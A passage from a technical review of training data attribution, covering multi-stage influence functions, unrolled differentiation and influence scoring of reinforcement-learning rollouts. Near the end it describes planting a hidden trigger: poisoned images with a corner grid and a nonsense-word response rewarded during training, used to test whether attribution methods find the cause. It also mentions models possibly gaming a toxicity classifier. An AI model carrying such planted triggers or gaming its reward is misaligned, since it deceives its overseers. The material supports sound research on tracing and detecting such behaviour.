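The influence of a single SFT or pretraining item also depends on what later stages do to the change it made. Gradient methods can estimate this influence with a chain of derivatives, which tracks the item's effect on the parameters at the end of its own stage, then on the parameters after the next stage, and finally on the behaviour.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, derived such a chain for pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In their simpler case, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained parameters $W$ alone and trains only a new output part $\Theta$ on top of them. If a pretraining item $z$ gets slightly more weight, the loss $f$ on a test example changes at the rate

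$$I_z = \Big[\nabla_W f^{\top} - \nabla_\Theta f^{\top} \big(\nabla^2_{\Theta\Theta} F\big)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\Theta W} F\Big]\, I_{z,W}$$

where $F$ is the fine-tuning loss and $I_{z,W}$ is the item's ordinary influence on $W$, calculated from the pretraining loss. The first term is the direct effect of the change in $W$. The second is there because fine-tuning would have found a different $\Theta$ on top of a different $W$. Suppose fine-tuning always makes $\Theta$ three times as large as $W$, and the test loss rises by 1 per unit of $W$ and by 2 per unit of $\Theta$. An item that moves $W$ by 0.5 then moves $\Theta$ by 1.5, and the loss rises by 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. A calculation that held $\Theta$ fixed would have found only 0.5.

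The derivation assumes that each stage ends at a minimum of its loss. This causes a problem when fine-tuning updates all the parameters, as it usually does for language models. If the fine-tuning loss has only one minimum, fine-tuning reaches it from any starting point, so pretraining has no influence on the result. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty, $\alpha \lVert W - \bar{W} \rVert^2$, to the fine-tuning loss, as if training had kept the parameters $W$ close to their pretrained values $\bar{W}$. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, a fraction $2\alpha/(h + 2\alpha)$ of any shift in the pretrained parameters then remains after fine-tuning. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that is about 2% where the curvature is 1, and 67% where it is 0.01.

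The real fine-tuning run had no such penalty, so $\alpha$ is a guess. The absolute size of the scores depends on $\alpha$, but the ranking of the items is less sensitive to it, at least if $\alpha$ is small.

Chen and colleagues tested the scores on small image classifiers. They pretrained one on birds and frogs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, fine-tuned it on the other eight classes, and then repeated both stages with single pretraining images removed. The correlation between the scores and the true changes in loss was 0.62 with the pretrained part frozen and 0.40 when fine-tuning updated it. On handwritten digits, with the pretrained part frozen, the correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.17 when they left the curvature out of the formula. Chance differences between retrainings may partly explain why the correlations were not higher. Still, when fine-tuning updated the pretrained part, which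 is the case closest to language-model training, the scores explained about 16% of the variance in the loss changes.

The practical gain was small too. Removing the 10% of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy on the second task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing 10% at random lowered it to 58.08%.

### The same chain for language models

The chain requires inverting two Hessians, which is impossible to do directly for a large model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, replace each one with an approximation called EK-FAC. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds a substitute from two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for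 the gradients at its outputs, plus a million corrected scaling values. That is three million numbers in all. The method also ignores the interactions between weight matrices. The influence score is then

$$I(z, q) = \nabla m(q, \theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top} \big(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I\big)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_{\text{pt}}(z, \theta^{\text{pt}})$$

with $m$ for the measured behaviour on a query $q$, and the labels pt and ft for the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Read from the right, it starts with the item's gradient at the pretrained checkpoint, converts that into a shift in the pretrained parameters, passes the shift through fine-tuning, and measures the effect on the query. The derivation would also give an overall factor of $\alpha$, which the published formula leaves out. This changes the size of every score equally and so doesn't affect the ranking.

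To check whether fine-tuned models stay near their starting points, Bao and colleagues compared two pairs of released models, BLOOM with BLOOMZ (560 million parameters) and Pythia with dolly-v2-3b (about 3 billion). In each pair, the distance between the two models' weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector. This supports a penalty for distance, but it doesn't show that either stage had reached a minimum, which the derivation also requires.

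In their main test, they asked BLOOMZ factual questions and checked whether the highest-scoring sentences stated the relevant fact. The two-stage method did better than an ordinary influence function, plain gradient similarity and a search for shared words, as long as the damping (a constant added to the curvature to keep the inverse stable) was small. With more damping, the gradient-based methods performed almost the same. Even the best result was, they say, far from perfect retrieval. They did not remove the sentences and retrain the model, so the test measures whether the method finds relevant text, not whether that text caused the answer.

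They also compared EK-FAC scores with scores from a slower solver and found a rank correlation of 0.61. After about 70 minutes of preparation, EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds per 500 candidates, while the slower solver took 914. This was not a causal test, because both methods calculate the same influence function. The model was also small and had a single training stage.

In a case study, dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score says that they are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie was made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article also mentions Chinese restaurants, and it might have contributed to the mistake by linking fortune cookies with them, or it might just be about the same subject. Scoring all the pretraining data would require as much gradient computation as a full pass of training, so the method scores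 only texts whose meaning resembles the query. This makes it more likely to find articles on the same subject, and it would miss any text that caused the behaviour without resembling the query.

### Following the training steps

Another approach is to drop the assumption that training reached a minimum and follow the updates themselves. This is called unrolling. Wang and colleagues use it to estimate what they call the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, the change in the final loss if an item is missing from one particular step $s$ while all later batches stay as they were:

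$$\ell(\theta'_T, q) - \ell(\theta_T, q) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the actual final model, $\theta'_T$ is the final model trained without the item, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $k$. Each later step multiplies the existing difference between the two models by $I - \eta_k H_k$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference along a direction with curvature 2 shrinks to 80% of its size at each step, and to 11% after ten steps. Along a flat direction, the difference stays the same. Along a direction with curvature −2, it grows by 20% at each step and is about six times as large after ten.

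The product lets the formula distinguish early influence from late influence. If the model is trained on one copy of a text at the start and another at the end, the formula multiplies the effect of the first copy by thousands of factors and the effect of the second by almost none. An ordinary influence function has no such product, so it gives both copies the same score.

In one example, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes over a set of Wikipedia articles and used a copy of one training text, about a military video game, as the test text. After the first pass, a text about war history ranked higher in influence on the test text than the identical training text did. After the second and third passes, the identical text ranked highest, as one would expect. They attribute the first result to the model having seen that text in the long middle stretch of the first pass, where influence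 is low.

They also checked the estimates against retraining a small network for handwritten digits, and found a high rank correlation whether they removed an item from one pass or from all of them. For larger models they compress the gradients before storing them, but the stored vectors still took 171 gigabytes for a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of a large text collection. The method treats the optimiser as plain gradient descent, which they acknowledge is a limitation for models trained with Adam.

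SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, gets by with a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, which can be the actual stages, and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each. For an item in the first of two stages, removal shifts the final parameters by approximately

$$\Delta\theta_T \approx \frac{1}{N_1}\, e^{-\eta_2 K_2 \bar{H}_2} \big(I - e^{-\eta_1 K_1 \bar{H}_1}\big) \bar{H}_1^{-1}\, \bar{g}_1$$

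where $N_1$ is the number of items in the first stage, $\bar{g}_1$ is the item's average gradient, and $\eta$, $K$ and $\bar{H}$ are the learning rate, number of steps and average curvature of each stage. Everything after the first exponential describes the shift at the end of the first stage, including the fact that training may have stopped early. The first exponential gives the part that survives the second stage. If that stage has 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, 90% survives in a direction with curvature 0.1, 37% at curvature 1, and less than 1% at curvature 5.

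So a longer second stage erases more of the first stage's effect. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their scores, whose average size fell from 0.22 to 0.15 when they tripled the fine-tuning examples and steps.

The two-stage tests of SOURCE used image classifiers. In one, a network learned digits rotated at four angles and then digits at a fifth, and the task was to trace its behaviour on the fifth angle back to the first-stage images. SOURCE performed better than TracIn and influence functions. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the experimenters merged the data from both when testing them. However, in a single-stage test, every method's predictions correlated much less with the results of retraining when only one item was removed. The largest model in the experiments was a GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters, which was trained in only one stage.

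*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that SOURCE also assumes gradients and curvature to be independent within a segment. Both SOURCE and Bao and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton version of the curvature, which is never negative for ordinary training losses. In these estimates, a later stage can therefore shrink or preserve a difference in the parameters, but can't enlarge it. A small difference may still affect the final model's behaviour more than it affected the earlier model's. But if a second stage magnifies what the first one did, as reinforcement learning did in the goblin example, these methods could easily underestimate the first stage's effect.

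### Exact influence in one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative of a whole training run exactly, which can help show how much of the error comes from such approximations. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same model. The algorithm then works backwards from the final measurement. At each step, it reloads the training state, calculates how much each item's weight in that batch contributed, and passes the remaining gradient back to the previous step. The state includes Adam's running averages, so the method doesn't have to treat Adam as plain gradient descent.

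They tested this by removing random subsets of 1% of the training data. For a small image classifier, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of actual retraining, against 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instructions. There the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that the usual approximations cause much of the error, at least in a single stage with fixed data.

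Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. Accuracy declines as the removed share grows towards 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes. Removing a whole stage, as in the goblin table, is a much larger change than any tested.

The run must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an item's weight changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The method then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps, although Wang and colleagues found unusually high influence in a similar opening phase of pretraining.

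Fixing the randomness also changes what is being estimated. Ilyas and Engstrom ask how a specific model would have turned out with different data, whereas SOURCE estimates an average over the random order of the batches. A company investigating goblins in a released model needs the result for that model, but if it is about to train a successor with the same recipe, it needs the average. Repeating the exact calculation for several seeds gives an estimate of the average, but the result for a specific model can't be recovered from the average.

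### What a reinforcement learning stage breaks

| Method | Must training converge? | What happens to later data? | What must developers keep? | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | yes, in both stages | same dataset | the model after each stage | fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model |
| Bao and colleagues | yes, in both stages | same dataset | the model after each stage | the same, plus approximate curvature |
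| Wang and colleagues | no | the same batches in the same order | compressed gradients for every item | plain gradient descent |
| *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* | no | random batches from the same dataset | a few checkpoints per stage | stable gradients and curvature within a segment |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | no | the same batches in the same order | enough to reconstruct every training state | a deterministic, smooth run |

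None of these papers tests a reinforcement learning stage, and it is doubtful that such a stage trains to convergence. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model kept improving when its developers extended the run, so it had not converged when it was first released. Storage is a lesser problem, since a company can save checkpoints, rollouts and rewards if it plans ahead.

The Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as it is when the model learns to imitate a text. Under GRPO, a negative advantage reverses the sign of a response's loss and therefore of its curvature. Pushing a model away from a response can then magnify an existing difference between two models, and an approximation that excludes negative curvature will miss this.

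All five methods also assume that the later data would have been the same without the item. In reinforcement learning this is false, because the changed model would have generated different rollouts. The estimates therefore omit the future-data correction in Rege's decomposition. Fixing the random seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, wouldn't recover it. Suppose the sampler picks "goblin" whenever a random number is below the word's probability, and that the probability is 0.30 and the number drawn is 0.31. Raising the probability to 0.32 would change the word and possibly everything after it, but a tiny increase would change nothing. A derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes, so even an exact derivative of the run would treat every rollout as fixed and give only the replay influence.

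The problem can begin before reinforcement learning. The preference data for Tülu 3 include responses generated by its SFT checkpoint. Removing an item from the SFT data would therefore have changed both that checkpoint and some of the data used for DPO.

In the goblin example, keeping the later data fixed means training the base model on rollouts from a run that started with the SFT model. Goblin mentions are five times as common in the earliest of these rollouts as in the base model's own responses, and they become more common as the run goes on. If the grader rewards these mentions, the base model could easily end up well above the 4% it reaches when trained on its own rollouts. SFT would then be credited with less than its 36 points, because part of its effect is already in the rollouts.

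## Estimating the influence of rollouts in practice

When a model generates its own training data, the easiest approach is to analyse one batch at a time. Hu and colleagues score each record in a batch of rollouts by its effect on the next update, taking the rest of the batch as fixed.

The method is for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy (the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions) fills a buffer with records (2,048 in the control tasks), each containing a state, the action the policy chose, the reward and an estimated advantage. Unlike GRPO, PPO estimates the advantage with a critic, by measuring how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. PPO then trains the policy on the buffer several times, limiting how far the policy can change, and empties the buffer before the next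 round.

### Scoring one batch

A score needs a target, meaning the aspect of the model's behaviour that one wants to explain. Hu and colleagues define two:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{A}^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

The first is the log-probability of an action $a$ in a state $s$. The action could be a driving agent braking behind another car, or a language model writing "goblin" at a certain point in a response. The second is a substitute for the expected total reward, which varies too much between episodes to give stable scores. It rises when the model makes actions with positive advantages more likely. The states, actions and advantages come from a reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, which is the policy at the start of the round, so the buffer can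 supply them.

The score is the TracIn sum restricted to one round, with the record's PPO objective in place of its loss. PPO raises this objective, so to a first approximation, a positive score means that training on the record also raised the target.

The filtering method calculates the scores only once per round, at the initial parameters. At those parameters, the gradient of the return target over the buffer equals the buffer's average policy gradient. Ignoring the critic's part of the loss, a record therefore gets a negative return score if its gradient has a negative dot product with that average. Suppose three records have gradients (3, 0), (3, 1) and (−3, 2). Their average is (1, 1), and their scores are 3, 4 and −1. The third record counts as harmful because its gradient opposes the other two, even if it is the one with the correct advantage.

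Hu and colleagues argue that the batch as a whole is a reasonable guide as long as PPO is improving the policy. To test this, they removed every record with a negative return score from a single round and retrained from the start of that round, repeating the test for different rounds. The policy usually performed better than after training on the full buffer, while removing a similar number of records at random usually made it worse. In one round of a motorway driving task, ordinary PPO made the agent worse, and filtered training made it worse still.

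They also examined the lowest-scoring records. In FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross a small grid without falling into holes, the critic had given many of these records a misleading advantage, positive for a step away from the goal or negative for a step towards it. Filtering out records with such errors, which requires no gradients, worked about as well in FrozenLake as filtering by influence score. In MiniGrid, a larger environment where the true advantages are harder to estimate, the same filter made training worse than no filtering.

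Hu and colleagues used the action target to follow how the driving agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the top records were those in which the agent slowed down and had a positive advantage, or did something else and had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records came mostly from situations similar to the one being studied. Towards the end, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise. If language models learn habits in a similar way, an investigator who only looks at rollouts that resemble the final habit could miss the ones that started it. But Hu and colleagues did not test whether removing the top records made the agent slow down less, so the three phases in the scores may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

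### Filtering in every round

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) turns the single-round test into a training algorithm. In each round, the policy fills a buffer, the algorithm drops some of the records with negative return scores, and the policy trains on the rest. On six control tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

Hu and colleagues tried several values for the share of negative records to drop and report the best one for each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it should. That share was 50% for some of the simpler tasks and only 6.25% for a two-legged walking robot. Dropping all negative records was often worse than dropping some, and they suggest this is because the effects of records don't simply add up.

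They also applied IIF to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the reward came from a classifier. GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, continued prompts from a collection of toxic text, and the classifier rewarded non-toxic continuations. Each record is a prompt with a whole response, and the return target uses the log-probability of the whole response and the advantage at its last token. IIF dropped about half the data in each round. It matched ordinary PPO in about a third of the rounds and a sixth of the computing time. This benefit depended heavily on the choice of return target. With the original target, which treats tokens separately, IIF improved faster at first but ended at about the same level as ordinary PPO.

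### Following a record into later rounds

A record's effect within its own round can differ from its effect on the policy several rounds later. Liu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on IIF, show this in LunarLander, where an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. They give two examples of records in which the agent's action helped steady the craft. These records looked harmful over a short horizon but were beneficial over more rounds. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

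Their method, RL-IF, estimates what happens if a record drops out of one update and training then continues with new rollouts. Let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the resulting difference in the parameters after step $j$ of round $t$, and $\Delta_t^{(0)}$ the difference at the start of that round, when the policy collects its data. In rounds after the one with the removed record, the difference follows

$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta_t}{b} H_t^{(j)}\Big)\, \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(0)}$$

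$$B_t^{(j)} = -\frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_{x \in D_t^{(j)}} \nabla \ell\big(\theta_t^{(j-1)}, x\big)\, \nabla \log P_t(x \mid \theta_t)^{\top}$$

where $b$ is the batch size, $H_t^{(j)}$ is the sum of the Hessians over the batch $D_t^{(j)}$, and $P_t(x \mid \theta_t)$ is the probability that the policy collects the record $x$. The first term is the optimisation effect. It's the same factor that Wang and colleagues multiply over the steps of training on fixed data. The second term is the sampling effect: the policy has changed, so it collects some records more often and others less often, and the update shifts accordingly.

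Suppose the model has one parameter and the difference at the start of a round is 0.1. The round has a single step, and its curvature shrinks the difference to 0.09. The batch also contains a record whose log-probability rises by 2 per unit of the parameter, so the difference of 0.1 makes the record about 20% more likely. Training on this record moves the parameter by 0.05, so the 20% increase adds 0.01 to the difference. The new difference is 0.10, and a tenth of it comes from the sampling effect.

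This avoids the problem that sampling isn't differentiable, because the second term uses only the probability of each sampled word, which changes smoothly with the parameters even though the word itself can't. The calculation works backwards from the final policy, so one pass yields the scores of all records in the run. The gradient of the target, here the return of the final policy, then converts each difference in parameters into a difference in behaviour.

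Liu and colleagues first tested the method with the later rollouts held fixed, as in a replay. Its scores correlated strongly with the measured effects of removing records, and the correlation fell slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn did well at one round but poorly at longer horizons.

A harder test lets the changed policy collect new data. For two simulated robots, a four-legged one called Ant and a running one called HalfCheetah, they removed random subsets of records over two consecutive rounds and retrained 32 times for each subset. They then computed linear datamodeling scores:

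| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, though on HalfCheetah the gap is less than two standard errors of the difference. The sampling term had almost no effect. All the correlations are low. As Vary and colleagues showed for other models, chance differences between retrainings can push such a score well below its true value, and Liu and colleagues describe the effects of single records as tiny compared with the randomness of the environment. They don't estimate how high a perfect method would have scored, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to noise and how much to RL-IF.

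### How large is the sampling effect?

Liu and colleagues conclude from this evidence and a theorem that one can often drop the sampling term. But Rege proves that ignoring the effect on later data can give a rollout's influence the wrong sign. The two results are compatible. Rege's reversal occurs in an invented bandit with a learning rate above 1, and the gap shrinks quickly at lower rates in the same bandit. The Ant and HalfCheetah experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001, though with Adam, so the number isn't directly comparable.

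Two rounds also give the sampling effect very little chance to act. A record from the first round can change only the second round's data, and a record from the second can't change any data before the test ends. If each round added a little to the effect, a test this short would not reveal the accumulation.

The theorem covers longer runs, but only if the learning rate falls quickly. Ten rounds after the removed record it must be a tenth of its value in the first round after the removal, and after a thousand rounds a thousandth. Under this schedule, the sampling effect over $H$ rounds is at most a fraction

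$$e^{\alpha} H^{\alpha} - 1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G \sqrt{L_{\max}}\; \eta_0}{(1 - \eta_0 \Lambda)^2}$$

of a bound on the optimisation effect. $G$ limits the size of the gradients and $\Lambda$ the curvature, $\eta_0$ sets the learning rate, and $L_{\max}$ measures how strongly the probabilities of the rollouts depend on the parameters. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the fraction after a thousand rounds is about 8%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 120%, which no longer rules out a sampling effect larger than the optimisation effect. Liu and colleagues say that the gap grows only logarithmically if $\eta_0 \Lambda$ is small. That isn't quite enough, since $\alpha$ can still be large if $G$ or $L_{\max}$ is.

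If the learning rate doesn't fall, the same proof gives a weaker bound. If the sampling effect adds at most 1% per round at a constant rate, the bound on the fraction after $H$ rounds is $1.01^H - 1$, which is about 10% after 10 rounds and 170% after 100. The settings listed for the paper's experiments give a single learning rate per task and don't mention any decay. The true effect may be far below these bounds, but the theorem doesn't show that it is small beyond a few dozen rounds at a constant rate.

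A small bound on the sampling effect also doesn't guarantee that every individual score has the right sign. The theorem compares the largest possible size of each effect over all directions in the parameters. A rollout's optimisation effect on the behaviour may be close to zero, because later updates erased it or because it points in an unrelated direction. A small sampling effect can then determine the sign. Such errors would barely affect the datamodeling test, because it adds up the scores of 4,096 records at a time, as many as a round normally collects in these tasks.

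The version of RL-IF with the sampling term also leaves out part of the sampling effect. In a control task, an action influences which states the agent visits next. Liu and colleagues approximate the change in a record's probability by the change in the probability of its action given its state, which omits the change in how often the agent reaches that state. The two versions differed very little on Ant and HalfCheetah, so the modelled part of the sampling effect was small there, but the omitted part could have been larger.

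Their own results include a task in which the sampling term helps. On FrozenLake, they used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of individual removals, again with new rollouts and a horizon of two rounds. The correlation was 0.687 with the sampling term, 0.461 without it, and 0.538 for TracIn. The standard errors of the last two figures are about 0.16, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that leaving out the sampling term can make the estimates much less accurate even over two rounds.

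To find out why, they measured the quantities from the theorem. FrozenLake had lower curvature than the robot tasks (1.3, compared with 65 for HalfCheetah and 2,400 for Ant) and a learning rate 50 times as high. Training on the robot tasks also included a penalty for moving away from the policy that collected the data, with a weight of 1 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Ant, while FrozenLake had no such penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy changes, and the curvature figures include it, so it may partly explain why the sampling effect was so small for the robots.

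It's hard to predict from this what happens in language models. Developers typically use very low learning rates, and many penalise distance from an earlier model, both of which should keep the sampling effect small. But a rollout can be thousands of tokens long, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If all tokens contribute equally, $\sqrt{L_{\max}}$ is about 100 times as large for a response of 10,000 tokens as for a single token. Runs are also long. Olmo 3's largest reasoning model, for example, trained for 2,300 steps. Liu and colleagues consider it an open question when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

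A developer could measure the sampling effect without an influence estimator. They could go back to a checkpoint, remove a large set of rollouts from the next update, and continue training twice, once on the recorded data and once on new rollouts. After enough repeats, the average difference between the two continuations would be the sampling effect for that set. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a measurement on a language model.

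### Filtering over several rounds

RINSE, the filtering algorithm that Liu and colleagues build on RL-IF, doesn't depend on the sampling effect being small. It first trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, stopping early if the return falls. It then scores all records from the window without the sampling term and removes a fixed share of those with negative scores (10% in most of the control tasks, but 50% in FrozenLake), starting with the most negative. Finally, it goes back to the start of the window and trains again on the remaining records. Because this second training replays recorded data, the score without the sampling term estimates the right quantity within the window, however large the sampling effect would be with new rollouts. RINSE's success is therefore not evidence that the sampling effect is small.

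On six kinds of control task, RINSE matched ordinary PPO's performance with over 40% fewer rollouts on average. It also needed fewer rollouts than IIF on every task. However, scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer, and on Ant and FrozenLake RINSE took slightly longer than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

In the language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues again trained GPT-Neo to produce less toxic text, for 300 rounds with windows of two. RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, its text was slightly more varied, and it was more predictable to a separate language model, which is a rough sign of fluency.

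IIF was only slightly faster than ordinary PPO in this experiment, although Hu and colleagues had needed only a third as many rounds with it on nearly the same task. This experiment used smaller batches and dropped only a tenth of the records with negative scores, while Hu and colleagues dropped about half of all the data, so the benefit of IIF seems to depend strongly on such settings. Both teams also measured toxicity on held-out Wikipedia comments with a second classifier, in case the model had only learned to score well on the first. The second classifier was made for Danish, but the comments are in English, so it's unclear how well it measures toxicity here.

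### Removing episodes, prompts or penalties

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies the same idea to language models that solve reasoning problems. Its method, I-PPO, scores a whole response by the inner product of its PPO gradient with a gradient from a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. It drops responses with negative scores and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. The score therefore estimates how a response affects the likelihood of good written solutions over a single update.

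The I-PPO experiments used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and covered mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. Llama 3, the largest model, correctly answered 68.3% of a set of school mathematics problems after I-PPO, compared with 55.7% after ordinary PPO. Dropping half of the responses at random did worse than I-PPO. But I-PPO uses the validation solutions throughout reinforcement learning, while ordinary PPO has no access to them at that stage. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information about what good solutions look like, even if the scores are poor estimates of each response's influence.

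Shu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for faulty reasoning, such as skipped steps or errors that cancel out, in responses with correct answers. Faulty reasoning was more common among responses with negative scores, which suggests that the scores reflect something that a reward for correct answers misses. This finding is weaker evidence that the scores measure influence, because a response that looks unlike the validation solutions will tend to get a low score whether or not training on it does any harm.

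Other methods score prompts instead of responses. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) deals with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. Before training, the initial model answers every prompt several times. During training, the method reweights these old responses to estimate the gradient that each prompt would produce in the current model, and compares it with the gradient for a validation prompt. This avoids generating new responses for every estimate, but it relies on the current model staying close to the initial one. A habit developed during training may break that assumption, and if the old responses don't contain the habit, reweighting them can't show which prompts reinforce it.

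The influence of a prompt also depends on earlier stages of training. *Behavior Injection* (2025) trains several models on different SFT data, then estimates how much a prompt and its group of responses affect performance on other data in one step of reinforcement learning. The SFT data designed to prepare the model for reinforcement learning gave higher estimated influence and the fastest growth in reward. Two other ways of augmenting the SFT data gave about the same influence as ordinary SFT. So a score calculated for one SFT model may not hold for another, even with the same prompts and grader.

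Removing a rollout removes both the event and its reward. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) separate the two for a simulated driving agent. The agent uses a table instead of a neural network. The table holds an estimated value for every combination of situation and action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. Each experience updates one entry. With a complete log of these updates, one can replay the training exactly, either leaving out certain updates or keeping them but removing their penalties.

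One test removed all bad experiences from the last part of training, such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to yield, and another removed only their penalties. With its full training, the agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but it never did after either removal. In an earlier stage with a pedestrian, it reached the goal 34 times with full training, 32 times without the bad experiences and 10 times without their penalties alone. In that stage, removing only the penalties was therefore much worse than removing the experiences altogether. An update without its penalty can still credit the agent for the progress it made, so the agent may learn to favour a dangerous action.

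In one case, the agent braked and steered left at a point where it could have accelerated straight ahead. The value of braking was 6.14 higher than that of accelerating. The replay traced this preference to training episode 435, in which the agent had accelerated straight ahead in the same situation and left the road. Without that experience, the difference was −1.49 and the agent chose to accelerate. With the experience but without its penalty, the difference was only 0.48, but the agent still braked.

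Part of the large effect in the last stage may come simply from changing so many updates. The bad experiences made up about 22% of that stage's updates, and Irfan and colleagues did not remove an equal number of ordinary ones for comparison. They also point out that replay doesn't show how the agent would have explored without these experiences. The distinction between an event and its penalty would still be useful for language models. A developer who finds that a rollout encouraged goblins may want to know what would have happened if the grader had scored it lower, which is a different question from what would have happened if the model had never trained on it.

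### When better training says little about the scores

Most of these methods are evaluated by whether they improve training, which they can do even if their scores aren't accurate estimates of influence. Dropping records that disagree with the rest of their batch, for example, could help just by making the updates less noisy. In FrozenLake, filtering on errors in the advantage did about as well as filtering on influence. Comparisons with random filtering show that the scores contain useful information, but that information could be about a record's quality, its agreement with the batch or its resemblance to a validation set.

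Conversely, filtering can work poorly even when the scores for individual records are correct. If two records each do harm but also correct each other's errors, removing both can be worse than removing only one. The poor results from dropping all negative records in IIF therefore don't prove that the scores were wrong.

Removing data and retraining gives more direct evidence, but the findings are narrower. The IIF experiments removed all negative records within single rounds, which tests whether the group was harmful but gives little information about any one record. For RL-IF, agreement was good when the rollouts stayed fixed, but correlations were only about 0.2 for two robots with new rollouts. The result on FrozenLake was mixed. All of this evidence comes from control tasks with small networks.

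All of these removal tests also measure the return or a related loss. Finding the source of a verbal tic requires estimating influence on a specific behaviour, which may have little to do with the reward. Hu and colleagues' action target fits this purpose better, but they never tested it by removal. They acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so even a high score for a rollout that mentions goblins doesn't establish that the model would mention goblins less often if it had not been trained on that rollout.

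## Tests in which the cause was planted

Checking whether an attribution method has found the rollout that caused a model to mention goblins requires knowing which rollout it was, and in ordinary training nobody knows. Retraining without the top-ranked rollouts is only a partial substitute. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that retraining can show that a set of items mattered, but not that these are the items driving the behaviour. Removing a hundred rollouts might stop the model from mentioning goblins because ten of them caused the behaviour, and the other ninety would be wrongly counted as causes. Retraining is also a noisy measure when the changed model generates new rollouts, as in the robot tests of Liu and colleagues.

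Planting a behaviour avoids this problem. Experimenters train the model on a behaviour it would not otherwise learn, record which training items carry it, and count how many of those items the method ranks near the top. In an image example from the same 2026 paper, 1% of the training pictures have a small black-and-white grid in one corner and a wrong label. The trained network then mislabels nearly every test picture with the grid, and those training pictures are known to be the cause.

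### A nonsense word with a known origin

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026), an independent researcher, plants a behaviour in online reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour is to answer the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT". The paper's open test suite is called BehaviorTrace.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, would almost never write QZXBT unprompted, and GRPO can only reinforce what a model writes, so training began with a 200-step SFT warm-up on 10 examples of the right answer. The model then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four prompts and four responses per prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, half of the responses, chosen at random, were eligible for a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the responses that earned the bonus, which make up about 9% of the run, or roughly 1,500 of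 16,000 rollouts.

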